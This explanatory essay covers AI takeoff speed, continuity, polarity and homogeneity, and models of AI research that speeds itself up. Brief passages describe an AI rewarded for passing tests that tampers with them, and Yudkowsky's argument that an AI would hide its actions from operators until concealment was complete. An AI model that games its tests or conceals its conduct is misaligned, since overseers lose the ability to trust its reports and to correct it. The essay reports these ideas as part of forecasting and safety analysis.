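# AI takeoff: how fast, how concentrated and how uniform the arrival of advanced AI will be

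## What is an AI takeoff, and in what ways can takeoffs differ?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable, along with the changes this brings to the world. Researchers disagree about when it begins and ends. Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord propose that it starts when an AI first comes near human level, and ends either when an AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or when AI does almost all economically productive work. These two endpoints could be years apart, since an AI might outdo every engineer long before people had rebuilt factories and hospitals around it. The capabilities takeoff is the growth in what AI can do, and the impact takeoff is the growth in its effects on the economy and society.

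Takeoff concerns what happens once advanced AI arrives, while timelines, the other common subject of AI forecasts, concern when it arrives. Two forecasters may both expect human-level AI in 2035, but one may expect AI far beyond human level by the end of that year and the other not until 2060. They would give a government very different advice, even though they agree on timelines.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists the speed of capability gain and the speed of economic transformation as separate points of dispute, apart from the question of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. It defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The study discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose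 median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap between these dates bears at most on the lag between capability and deployment. It isn't a forecast of a very slow takeoff, because neither date marks the arrival of AI far beyond human level. The wording of a question can also move such answers by ten to fifteen years.

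### A short history of the idea

The idea that machines might quickly overtake people is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) names as a forerunner the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1949 that automata above a critical level of complexity could build automata more complex than themselves. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers.

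Later writers usually begin with Irving John Good, a statistician who had served on Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The passage that made the paper famous, which Bostrom (2014) quotes in full in *Superintelligence*, defines such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

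The deduction implies that machine intelligence would increase, but not how quickly. It doesn't include an estimate of how long each round of design would take, or account for the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the one before. A machine could also outdo any single person without outdoing the many thousands of people who together design chips and software. The passage also leaves open who would control the machine. Muehlhauser quotes a writer named Cade, who wrote in 1966 that a nation led by a superhuman machine would rise quickly to world domination, that other nations would have to follow suit or submit, and that the process would end in one supreme authority over the whole Earth.

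The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that last idea its modern name, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify.

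In *Superintelligence* he turned to the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and compared it to a train that is likely to rush through "Humanville Station" without stopping. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary from 2014, sets out the book's three classes of takeoff: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Behind them stands a simple equation:

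rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows twice as fast. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply after "crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The summary notes that the equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on claims about how optimization power and recalcitrance will behave. It finds the chapter's case for an unusually rapid rise too qualitative to support that conclusion.

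In the debates that followed, people often used "fast takeoff" for two different things: AI going from human level to far beyond it in little time, and progress breaking suddenly from its earlier path. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes the two as speed and continuity. It treats continuity as a measure of surprise, so a discontinuity is a jump in capability far above what the earlier trend predicted. Very rapid progress can still be continuous if it follows the predicted trend.

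In 2020, the researcher Evan Hubinger added another dimension, homogeneity, which is how similar deployed AI systems will be to one another, especially in their goals. He thought that speed and continuity had received a great deal of attention but that homogeneity mattered more.

### How developers build AI systems

Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random, and the network can do nothing useful. During training, a program feeds the network text or other data, measures how far its output is from a target, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of these steps, the weights contain what the system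 has learned. They are stored as a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run copies of the system.

In this context, AI researchers use "algorithms" to mean the design of the network and the procedure that trains it. Better algorithms produce the same capability from less computation. "Compute" is short for computing resources, and it comes in two kinds. Training compute is the computation that produces the weights, and a developer uses a large amount of it once for each model. Inference compute is the computation needed to run the finished model each time it answers a question or carries out a task. Extra inference compute can also increase capability, because it lets a model work longer on a problem or lets more copies work on it side by side.

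Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a finished model's weights, usually with far less data and compute than the original training. A bank might fine-tune a general model on its own correspondence. This produces a new set of weights, but most of the new model's capabilities come from the original model.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI pursues the goals its developers intend. Suppose a company trains a system to write software and rewards it whenever the software passes a set of tests. The system is aligned in this respect if it comes to aim at working software, but not if it comes to aim at passing the tests by any means, including tampering with them when that is easier. A system that tampers with tests may still be an excellent programmer, because a gain in capability does not guarantee a gain in alignment, or the reverse.

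### Speed, polarity and homogeneity

Takeoff speed is measured by how long AI development takes to get from one named milestone to another. A fast takeoff and a slow one can lead to the same outcome, but a slow one gives people more time to prepare.

The words "fast" and "slow" are ambiguous without numbers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call a six-month takeoff fast, since their fast takeoffs last months, weeks or days. In Bostrom's scheme it is moderate. CeSIA would call it slow, since it describes slow takeoff as improvement over months or years and fast takeoff as a matter of days or even hours. People who argue over whether takeoff will be fast may therefore expect the same thing. Giving a duration between stated milestones removes that confusion, though economists and others have proposed measures that do not use calendar time.

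Polarity is the number of actors that hold comparable power after the takeoff. A unipolar outcome has one, and a multipolar outcome has several. A town with one grocer may sell as much bread as a town with six grocers of similar size, but a customer who quarrels with the only grocer has nowhere else in town to buy it.

Bostrom calls the most extreme form of lead a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Because the definition concerns what the holder could do, an actor might have such an advantage and decline to use it, in which case no singleton forms. A singleton could also form without anyone ever holding a decisive advantage, for example if all sufficiently advanced societies converged on the same values.

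Copies of the same AI program can count as separate actors. Grace points out that all the running copies of a program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners might control different copies and use them for different ends. She regards that as the usual outcome for new technologies. The number of actors is therefore separate from the number of distinct AI designs, which is a matter of homogeneity.

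Homogeneity is how alike AI systems or their developers are in some stated respect, such as algorithms, training data, goals or safety practice. CeSIA compares high homogeneity to a farm that grows a single crop. The farmer has less to learn and manage than with many crops, but is more likely to lose everything in one season because a single blight can destroy the whole crop.

AI systems can be alike in some respects and different in others, so a claim that they are homogeneous means little unless it specifies which respects it covers. For example, a hospital and an advertising agency may license the same base model and fine-tune it on quite different data. Their systems then have the same algorithms, but whether they also have the same alignment is an open question, because it depends on how much fine-tuning changes a model's goals.

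A takeoff's position on one dimension doesn't determine its position on another. Hubinger illustrated this with a takeoff that is slow, continuous, multipolar and homogeneous, which he considered quite plausible. For example, a few dozen companies and governments could adopt AI over twenty years, with each year's systems improving on the last by about as much as the trend would suggest and no organisation getting far ahead. If they all built their systems in basically the same way, the systems would have nearly the same structure and alignment.

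Other combinations are just as coherent. One organisation could get far ahead of every rival and then build many different kinds of AI system, which would make the outcome unipolar and heterogeneous. Bostrom's concept of a singleton allows for this, since a singleton may contain many different agents that pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Takeoff could also be fast and multipolar, if several laboratories of similar strength all went from human-level AI to far beyond it within the same few months.

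The link people most often take for granted is between speed and polarity. A common view holds that if progress is gradual, it will spread through trade and theft, every leader will have rivals only slightly behind, and coalitions will form against whoever is in front. Kokotajlo (2019) describes and disputes this view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. The dispute is empirical, so the definitions of speed and polarity cannot settle it. The dimensions may well influence one another in practice. CeSIA, for instance, expects a fast takeoff to favour a unipolar outcome, because the first project to speed up could outpace the rest before they respond.

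These distinctions affect what happens when developers make a mistake. Speed determines how much time there is to correct it. When users find a way around a model's safeguards today, the developer can fix the weakness in the next version, but in a takeoff lasting days, people may no longer be able to change the next version. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* judges a slow takeoff more likely to end well on the whole, but observes that in one, AI would disrupt economies and societies well before it became superhuman. Polarity determines who can correct the mistake. Bostrom notes that when one state among many fails, others may overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as an example to its reformers. None of this can help people who live under a singleton that has gone bad. Homogeneity determines how far the mistake spreads. If most systems have the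 same flaw, it may appear everywhere at once, with no differently built system to fall back on, though a repair that works on one system has a good chance of working on the rest.

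## How is the speed of a takeoff measured, and does fast mean sudden?

Researchers have proposed several measures of takeoff speed, which differ mainly in the milestones they use. The same takeoff can be slow by one measure and fairly fast by another, and none of them determines whether progress will be smooth or come in a jump.

### Four measures of speed

Bostrom's scale measures the calendar time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The starting point is hard to date because AI overtakes people at some tasks long before others. For example, a program that beats every chess player may be unable to write a letter.

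Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used economic growth instead in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects an abrupt takeoff, later went through the essay passage by passage, and the two then debated it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

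At 3% growth a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years it must grow by about 19% a year, and to double in one year it must grow by 100%. Even Christiano's slow takeoff is therefore extremely fast by ordinary economic standards, and Richard Ngo notes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that it is much faster than any mainstream view. Christiano's test sorts takeoffs into two classes but doesn't measure how long they take, and it can't classify a world in which output never doubles within a year.

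In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. Because this depends on what AI could do, a hospital that refuses to use a capable system doesn't lengthen the takeoff by Davidson's measure, though it would slow the growth that Christiano measures.

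Takeoff speed can also be measured by the automation of AI research alone. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the report, Davidson says he expects AI to automate its own field before the rest of the economy. He expects that by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it will already be doing more than 20% of AI research, and progress will be quick. When he measures takeoff by AI research instead, his probability that it takes less than three years falls from about 50% to about 30%. Christiano has used a different milestone, the point at which AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume long timelines should reconsider once AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

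These measures can give very different results for the same takeoff. Suppose world output doubles between January 2028 and January 2032, grows by a fifth during 2032, and doubles again during 2033. Suppose also that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2029, reaches human level and can do all of them in January 2032, and becomes superintelligent that July. By Christiano's test this takeoff is slow, because the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins. On Bostrom's scale it is moderate, because AI takes six months to go from human level to superintelligence. Davidson's measure gives a duration of three years, ending when the period Bostrom measures begins.

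Now suppose that regulators had kept the AI of 2028 to 2031 out of most workplaces, and that output had grown by 3% a year until it suddenly doubled in 2033. The takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, even though AI had gained the same abilities on the same dates, because his measure depends on deployment as well as capability.

Christiano wrote that a slower takeoff means faster progress, since AI would have large effects on the world before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky objected that this comparison assumes superintelligence arrives on the same date either way. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect it to peak later, so counted from today, the large effects come later as well. Yudkowsky also thought that economic growth was the wrong measure. He expected world output to grow at about 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone within seconds. He was happy to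 predict that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, if the latter could include a superintelligence converting the solar system over a few days.

### Fast progress without a jump

Whether progress is discontinuous depends on its past as well as its speed. If an AI's score on some open-ended scale had doubled every month for years and continued to do so, it would grow about 4,000-fold in the next year without departing from its trend. There could also be a jump without a fast takeoff, if a new method delivered twenty years of expected progress in a day and progress then stalled for decades.

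*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates a jump in AI capabilities around human level, an intelligence explosion, and the later speed of economic growth. By its account, Yudkowsky expects both a jump and an explosion. Christiano expects an explosion without a jump, with the economy going through some doublings of about a year each along the way. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but thinks the economy could come to double every few weeks or months. All three expect very fast change, but only Yudkowsky expects a jump.

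### The debate over jumps

Christiano argues against jumps on the grounds that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one, and that the slightly worse one will have almost as large an effect on the world. He thinks most technologies have developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Yudkowsky accepts that a worse version of an invention nearly always comes first. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so. But he denies that the worse version usually has nearly as much effect. No earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas had grown to a tenth of Amazon's value, and a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with all but one of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions.

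His main evidence is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. By his estimate chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery in human brains, but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Natural selection works by adding a few genes at a time, so he infers that a small change to an ape's brain made a great many skills possible at once. Selection had shaped human brains for chipping stone and outwitting one another, yet people could later use them to design nuclear plants. If a small change can add so many skills to a brain, AI developers might come across a similar change too.

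Christiano replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because natural selection never favoured usefulness. Traits that aren't selected for can change abruptly, as can product features that designers ignore. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he expects it to rise steadily. Yudkowsky granted that deliberate design should alter the curve somewhat, but argued that this shows only that the evolutionary pattern might not recur, and that predicting a smooth curve requires separate evidence.

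The human case shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects, but we can't infer from one case how often developers will meet such changes. Ngo criticised Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but he called the arguments on this subject speculative and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

AI might also improve suddenly if it lacked one essential ingredient until late in its development. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain, where 99% of the work would presumably yield far less than 99% of the abilities. Otherwise, the size of the last step depends on how many breakthroughs remain. If AI needs only a few more, the last may cover much of the distance to human level, but if it needs a hundred, each is likely to be small. The paper counts up to nine as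 few and 10 to 100 as intermediate, although it does not settle what qualifies as a breakthrough. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named four that were still to come, but his were broader and might each break down into several.

Christiano thought key insights had played a fairly small part in past AI applications and asked for clear counterexamples. Yudkowsky offered several, including DeepMind's AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He argued that AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in how well programs played Go.

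Christiano attributed leaps like AlphaGo's to a large laboratory bringing money into a field where individual programmers had set the records. Improvement comes easily, he argued, where few people have invested. By the time AI could transform the world, he expected the industry to have spent trillions of dollars on research, which would make it hard for a newcomer to leap ahead. His argument depends on investment growing gradually, and he conceded that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

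Unused hardware could cause a jump even if the new method were a modest improvement. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which human-level AI arrives when there are already far more chips than it needs. Suppose a company with a million chips finds a way to run a human-level system on a thousand. It could run a thousand copies the same day, or fewer copies much faster. Yudkowsky imagined developers making a working artificial brain a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips.

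Christiano answered that before anyone paid for an AI that could take over the world, someone would have paid half as much, six months earlier, for one that could transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes that half the money buys roughly half the result and that developers can control the systems they sell. A company that could not control its most capable system would have good reason to keep it off the market, and if it did, outsiders would not see the weaker version that Christiano expected to come first.

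Yudkowsky also argued that smooth gains in ability can produce abrupt changes in behaviour. If an AI could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators, they would probably catch it, so it would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. The improvement from 95% to 100% might be gradual, but the operators would see a large and sudden change in behaviour.

The two also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano argued that if some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month, so the month-long version would happen first. Yudkowsky replied by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, almost none remain after 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times the size, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. The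 comparison shows that a small, smooth change can cross a threshold between a process that dies out and one that runs away, but it doesn't show that AI research has a threshold this sharp.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would separate their views. They considered Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, which was new in 2021. Christiano expected its revenue to rise quickly to an initial level under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two. Christiano complained that someone who won't say in advance what to expect can't later claim that events proved him right.

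Much of the difficulty came from Yudkowsky's view of regulation. He thought governments and other institutions would keep AI from raising output much before any catastrophe, because licensing rules and approval times already limit housing and medicine more than technology does. On that view, AI might earn little before even a very abrupt takeoff. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would reject better factories, robots and solar panels. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that if AI had clearly caused such growth, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

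### Jumps in the history of technology

Both men drew on a handful of favourite examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020, covers many more. For each technology, the researchers chose a measure, such as the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, and collected its historical record. They worked out how fast the measure had been improving and compared each new data point with the value expected from that trend, expressing the difference in years.

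For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point was plainly outside it.

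The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. Many of these jumps appeared in records too patchy to show a clear trend, and only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. On average, such jumps made up 14% of the total progress in a trend. These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose technologies where they expected to find them.

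*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, which include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

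Several of the ten were leaps on measures that mattered less than they seem to. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired about 25 times higher than any earlier gun on record but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable carried short messages far faster than a ship, but a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words. These cases support Christiano's claim, which is about usefulness. Nuclear weapons are a serious exception. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosive power cheaper, but their military importance was obvious at once.

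The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. The record for British warships fits an accelerating curve better, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Likewise, if AI progress has been accelerating, a researcher who extends the older, slower rate will find jumps that disappear against the accelerating curve.

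The transatlantic flight shows how gradual improvement can produce a leap. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further after 1903, but none could cross the ocean without stopping, so their speed didn't count towards the record for Atlantic crossings. Once they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required, sixteen years of gains in speed entered the record in one flight, when Alcock and Brown crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Missile speed was rising faster than aeroplane speed, and Grace notes that an observer could plausibly have forecast the jump from missiles by watching the separate trends.

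AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in its two AI cases. One was the strength of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network, won the main competition, but the earlier trend was based on only two years of data. A ten-year threshold is also coarse for AI. A developer that gained three years on its rivals overnight would have a very large lead, yet this method would not count the gain as even a moderate jump.

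### Recent AI: one benchmark and a combined index

AI results from 2026 include both a leap and a steady climb. The leap came on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to the foundation's results page. The foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

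That last figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and this one works the same way for every company's models. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model has in view. A chart that mixed harnesses would overstate how much the models had improved.

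The steady climb appears in the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research organisation, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's September page on Astra. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch had estimated a trend of about 15 points a year from data up to December 2025. At that rate, the index would have risen about 16 points in the thirteen months between the two models, and it rose 17. In AI Impacts' terms, Astra was a few weeks ahead of the trend.

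Both records can be accurate, because a benchmark score doesn't rise in proportion to the ability behind it. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps, all of which must be correct. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 1% of these puzzles. At 90% per step it will solve 12%, and at 98% it will solve 67%. Between the first model and the last, reliability per step rises by less than a quarter, but the score becomes nearly 60 times as high. As with the aeroplanes, years of improvement may barely change the score until the model is reliable enough to complete every step.

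The ARC-AGI-3 scores are consistent with something of this kind. Expressed as odds, they rose from about 1:200 in March to 1:2.3 on 24 July and 1.7:1 on 3 September. The odds grew about 86-fold in roughly four months, then nearly fourfold in six weeks, more than doubling each month on average in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but on this scale progress looks very fast without a sudden break. AI Impacts' method can't be used to express the size of the leap in years, because the benchmark had no history before March.

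Benchmark design makes such leaps more common. Designers want a test that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark tend to start near zero, and Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the ceiling within two years. At any time, scores are near zero on some benchmarks, rising steeply on others and near the ceiling on the rest. An index that places all the benchmarks on one scale can therefore rise evenly while individual scores leap.

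The index's steady trend is evidence against overall capability usually advancing in jumps. It is weaker evidence about any single skill, because a model could cross an important threshold in a skill such as concealing its actions while the combined score stayed on trend. The trend also doesn't test Yudkowsky's prediction about a more general kind of intelligence that AI may not yet have reached.

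However, Epoch found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Grace saw a similar pattern in some of her historical cases. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by about 0.4 degrees a year until a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and then by nearly 6 degrees a year. The jump that AI Impacts recorded in 1987 came at the start of that faster trend.

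## When does AI research done by AI speed itself up?

The faster rise in Epoch's index after April 2024 could be due entirely to companies spending more on chips and researchers, or partly to AI helping to build its successors, the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. AI researchers now work out when this loop would speed itself up using an equation from economics that allows for improvements becoming harder to find.

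In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They point out that AI could take over all AI research without causing such an acceleration, because each improvement might be much harder to find than the last. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better AI software alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

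### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995, in a theory of how research makes economies more productive. Applied to AI software, it is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work developers get from a given amount of computation. If A doubles, a job that took 1,000 chips takes 500. The left-hand side is how fast A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

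The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects the effort that researchers waste on duplicated work and coordination when many of them work at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of attempts to measure these quantities, cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong losses of this kind.

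The growing difficulty of ideas enters through β. Its effect is easiest to see in the version of the equation that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses, which divides both sides by A to give a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, a team that has made its software four times as efficient will improve it at half the previous percentage rate. A team of fixed size therefore makes smaller and smaller percentage gains each year, and steady growth requires more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern.

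AI can change the pattern by supplying the labour itself. If AI systems do all the research, then L = CA, where C is the compute that runs them. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A is now p = 1 + λ − β. Each time efficiency doubles, the extra labour multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises, even though C never changes. If λ is smaller, the rate falls. If they are equal, the rate stays constant and A grows exponentially.

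Growth therefore accelerates when p exceeds 1, or equivalently when r = λ/β exceeds 1. Here r, known as the returns to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce has also doubled, so it can do that research in the same time.

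*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses the letter r for the exponent called p here. As defined here, p and r cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. For example, when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, p is 1.3 and r is 2.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates the threshold with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The doublings then last 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows until it peters out. If the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases,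 but in the second the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed.

### How much faster?

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace also depends on λ and β separately. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table gives examples in which the first doubling takes 6 months and λ is 0.6.

| β | r | p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
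|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 81% | 0.9 months | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 93% | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 107% | 11.2 months | 84 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, measured by the computation needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

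With r = 1.2, the second doubling takes 5.6 months instead of 6, a difference that would be hard to notice without very good records. Progress can therefore be past the threshold and still look almost steady for a year or two. But because each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take only about 90 months in total. With r = 2, they take about 32 months. In both cases, the equation has A reaching infinity on a finite date, which is called singular growth.

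Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Researchers who use such models generally expect them to stop matching reality before the date arrives, just as a model of exponential population growth fails once the food runs out. Even so, such a model could stay accurate while efficiency rises many thousandfold.

Progress can also be very fast below the threshold. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote. They expect AI researchers to outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude soon after full automation, because the chips used to train a system can then run a huge number of copies of it. They suggest this could cut the doubling time to roughly a month or two, before any further acceleration.

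In one calculation, software efficiency first doubles in a month. With r = 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would still become 32 times as efficient in 300 days. With r = 3, all five doublings would take about 73 days. It might therefore be hard to tell in the first few months whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

These two calculations assume no duplicated effort, meaning that λ is 1. Duplicated effort makes both the speed-up and the slowdown more gradual. If λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last when r is 3, rather than 63%. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, rather than 35%.

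### Estimating r from human research

AI does not yet do all the research in any field, but Jones's equation also applies to human researchers. Eth and Davidson therefore looked at how much software had improved for a given increase in human research. If efficiency in a field doubled every 9 months while cumulative research effort doubled every 12.6 months, r would be 12.6/9, or 1.4.

Most of their numbers come from more careful statistical work by Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best allocation of limited resources), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.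 A preliminary internal analysis at Epoch suggested that r for large language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

Eth and Davidson then allowed for the fixed stock of chips, which brought their best guess for r to between about 0.5 and 2. In the worked example above, ten doublings take 28 months if r = 2. With the same λ and the same first doubling, they would take about 61 years if r = 0.5. Eth and Davidson consider a software intelligence explosion at least decently likely if nobody acts to prevent it, but say they can't be confident either way. Their range supports that uncertainty better than it supports calling an explosion likely.

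They made the allowance because human researchers have never worked with a fixed stock of chips. Each year they had more compute, which let them run more and larger experiments and look for methods that help only at large scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. Crediting all of the progress to the researchers therefore overstates what they could have done without the new hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses the separate dispute over how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

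Research effort is also hard to measure. For image recognition, Epoch counted the authors in a database who had published papers touching on both computer vision and deep learning. This count gives a student with one minor paper the same weight as the inventor of a widely used method. If the field attracted weaker researchers as it grew, effective effort rose more slowly than the number of authors, and the true r is higher than the estimate. If it attracted stronger ones, the true r is lower.

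Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the efficiency gains researchers have attributed to algorithmic progress might come from better training data, and much of the rest from a few methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, the historical record is weak evidence of how often a large team of AI researchers would find new methods with a fixed amount of compute.

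Epoch's image recognition estimate also measures how much computation it takes to train AI, but for the AI workforce to grow and keep the feedback loop going, AI has to take less computation to run. Training and running efficiency may well improve together. OpenAI found that the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled every 16 months, and the efficiency of running them every 15.

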